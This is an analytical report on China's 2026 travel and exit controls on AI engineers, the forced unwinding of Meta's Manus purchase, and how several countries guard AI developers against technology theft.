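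China's newest rules, the State Council (2026) regulation on exit and entry, took effect on September 15, 2026. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar citizens from leaving the country if they break export control or technology transfer rules in a way that may endanger "industrial security or technological security". The article's other bans last from six months to three years, but this one has no stated limit. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the ban, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. Those exceptions could easily cover most cases involving AI.

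Song and Guan, two lawyers in China, conclude in the Chinese version of their analysis, *841 号令深度解读* (2026), that the regulation adds no general requirement for AI engineers to get approval before they travel. However, Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the terms are vague and that outsiders will learn how Beijing uses them only from actual cases.

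### What the press says about travel

News reports describe much broader controls. On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported that agencies had begun requiring some AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. According to ThePrint's version of the report, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), officials choose founders, researchers and executives by their importance to the country rather than by seniority. Some engineers already had to report their trips but hadn't always needed permission.

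Bloomberg's report on the travel restrictions relied on anonymous sources. The industry ministry did not respond, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed approval to travel abroad, even for short trips. The Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, which summarized that report, stresses that this is not a total ban and that it is unclear how many families it affects.

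If the reports are right, officials are screening people who have broken no rule, so Article 4 can't be the legal basis. Officials may be relying on the counter-espionage law, or simply telling companies what they want, which in China can be enough to get them to comply.

Requiring approval for an engineer's trips abroad makes it harder for a foreign government or company to meet the engineer in person, and requiring it for the family's trips makes it harder for the engineer to leave for good. Beijing has some reason to worry, since few top Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions have moved back. But travel limits do nothing to stop hacking or online recruiting. Bloomberg also notes that ambitious engineers may now go abroad earlier in their careers, before the government considers them important. The policy would then drive away the people China most wants to keep.

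### Beijing undoes the Manus deal

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After Manus launched in March 2025, the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought the company in December 2025.

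China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal on January 8, 2026. The *Financial Times* later reported that authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving the country during the investigation. CISTEC, a Japanese research body on trade controls, thinks the new exit regulation gives such bans a clear legal basis.

On April 27 the office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to cancel it. The official announcement, published in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is a single sentence that cites "laws and regulations" but gives no reason. According to Zhou's *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), the decision was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase in China's AI sector under review rules that date from 2021.

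As Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* explains, the Manus deal was formally an American company buying a Singaporean one. China still treated Manus as a Chinese business. It could enforce this partly because founders with families, colleagues or travel plans in China have a lot to lose by refusing. A US regulator would have much less power over a company whose staff and servers had all moved abroad.

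Meta complied. In June it cut Manus off from its data systems and told its own staff to stop using the product, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the sale. By early September the founders were running Manus independently again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

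The order reversed the change of ownership, but it's much less clear that it protected the technology. More than five months passed between the sale and the reports that Meta had separated the data systems, and Meta's engineers can't unlearn what they saw in that time. Banning the sale before it closed would have been far more useful. Founders who want to sell abroad may now leave China sooner and more completely, although a regulation on outbound investment that took effect in July could make it harder for them to move their businesses out.

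### How Beijing describes the threat

China's published rules rarely mention the United States and instead cite industrial security, technological security and development interests. Official answers about the exit regulation, available in machine translation on the trading site Webull, list people who travel abroad and illegally transfer technology as one of the problems. The concern is therefore more about Chinese citizens taking knowledge out of the country than about foreigners breaking in.

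*The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, places the decision in the context of "white-hot" international competition in AI. Its title is a claim that Chinese AI companies may still expand abroad. Deng reports in *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'* that a spokesman for the planning agency similarly denied that Beijing had ever told technology firms to refuse foreign investment.

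Chinese agencies also accuse the United States of hacking. In October 2025 the state security ministry said the NSA had broken into China's national time service. When DeepSeek suffered a wave of cyberattacks in January 2025, state media said they came from American internet addresses, which is weak evidence because attackers can route traffic through any country. AFP notes that each government now accuses the other of stealing its AI models' capabilities. The US government has published a detailed list of companies and methods, but China has published much less, so outsiders can't judge whether its accusation is as well founded.

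China's internet regulator was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude, according to a September report cited by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. If the companies did, the distillation that American agencies complain about would also have sent Chinese users' data to an American company.

### Help, conditions and compulsion by country

The table leaves out EU law and lists the main measures rather than all of them.

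| | Help | Conditions | Compulsion | Evidence of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Warnings, model tests, possible help with vetting | Contract security rules, facility clearances | Export controls, investment screening, state laws on security plans | Prosecutions of insiders. No count of thefts prevented |
| United Kingdom | Advice from the NPSA and NCSC, model tests | Basic cyber certificates for some government contracts | Spying offenses, investment screening | Totals for screened deals, but little on AI developers |
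| France | Public investment, government checks on staff in restricted zones | Terms of defense contracts | Penalties for entering a zone without permission, investment screening | No public measure of thefts prevented |
| South Korea | Travel information on key specialists | Export approval for publicly funded core technologies | Prison for leaks | Police found 27 leaks abroad in 2024, of all kinds of technology |
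| Taiwan | Investigators' advice to technology firms | Travel approval tied to public funding | Prison for economic espionage | The TSMC case, which the company detected |
| China | Counter-espionage training | Secrecy approval for classified work | Exit bans, export limits, forced cancellation of deals | The Manus reversal. Nothing on whether travel limits stop leaks |

Of the figures in the table, South Korea's comes closest to measuring theft, but a rise could mean either more spying or better police work. The British figures are also ambiguous. Goodwin reports that 98.9 percent of deals went ahead without intervention, which could mean that few were dangerous, that dangerous buyers stayed away, or that officials missed some that were dangerous. None of these governments has published a test of whether a frontier developer on its territory could keep out a capable state.
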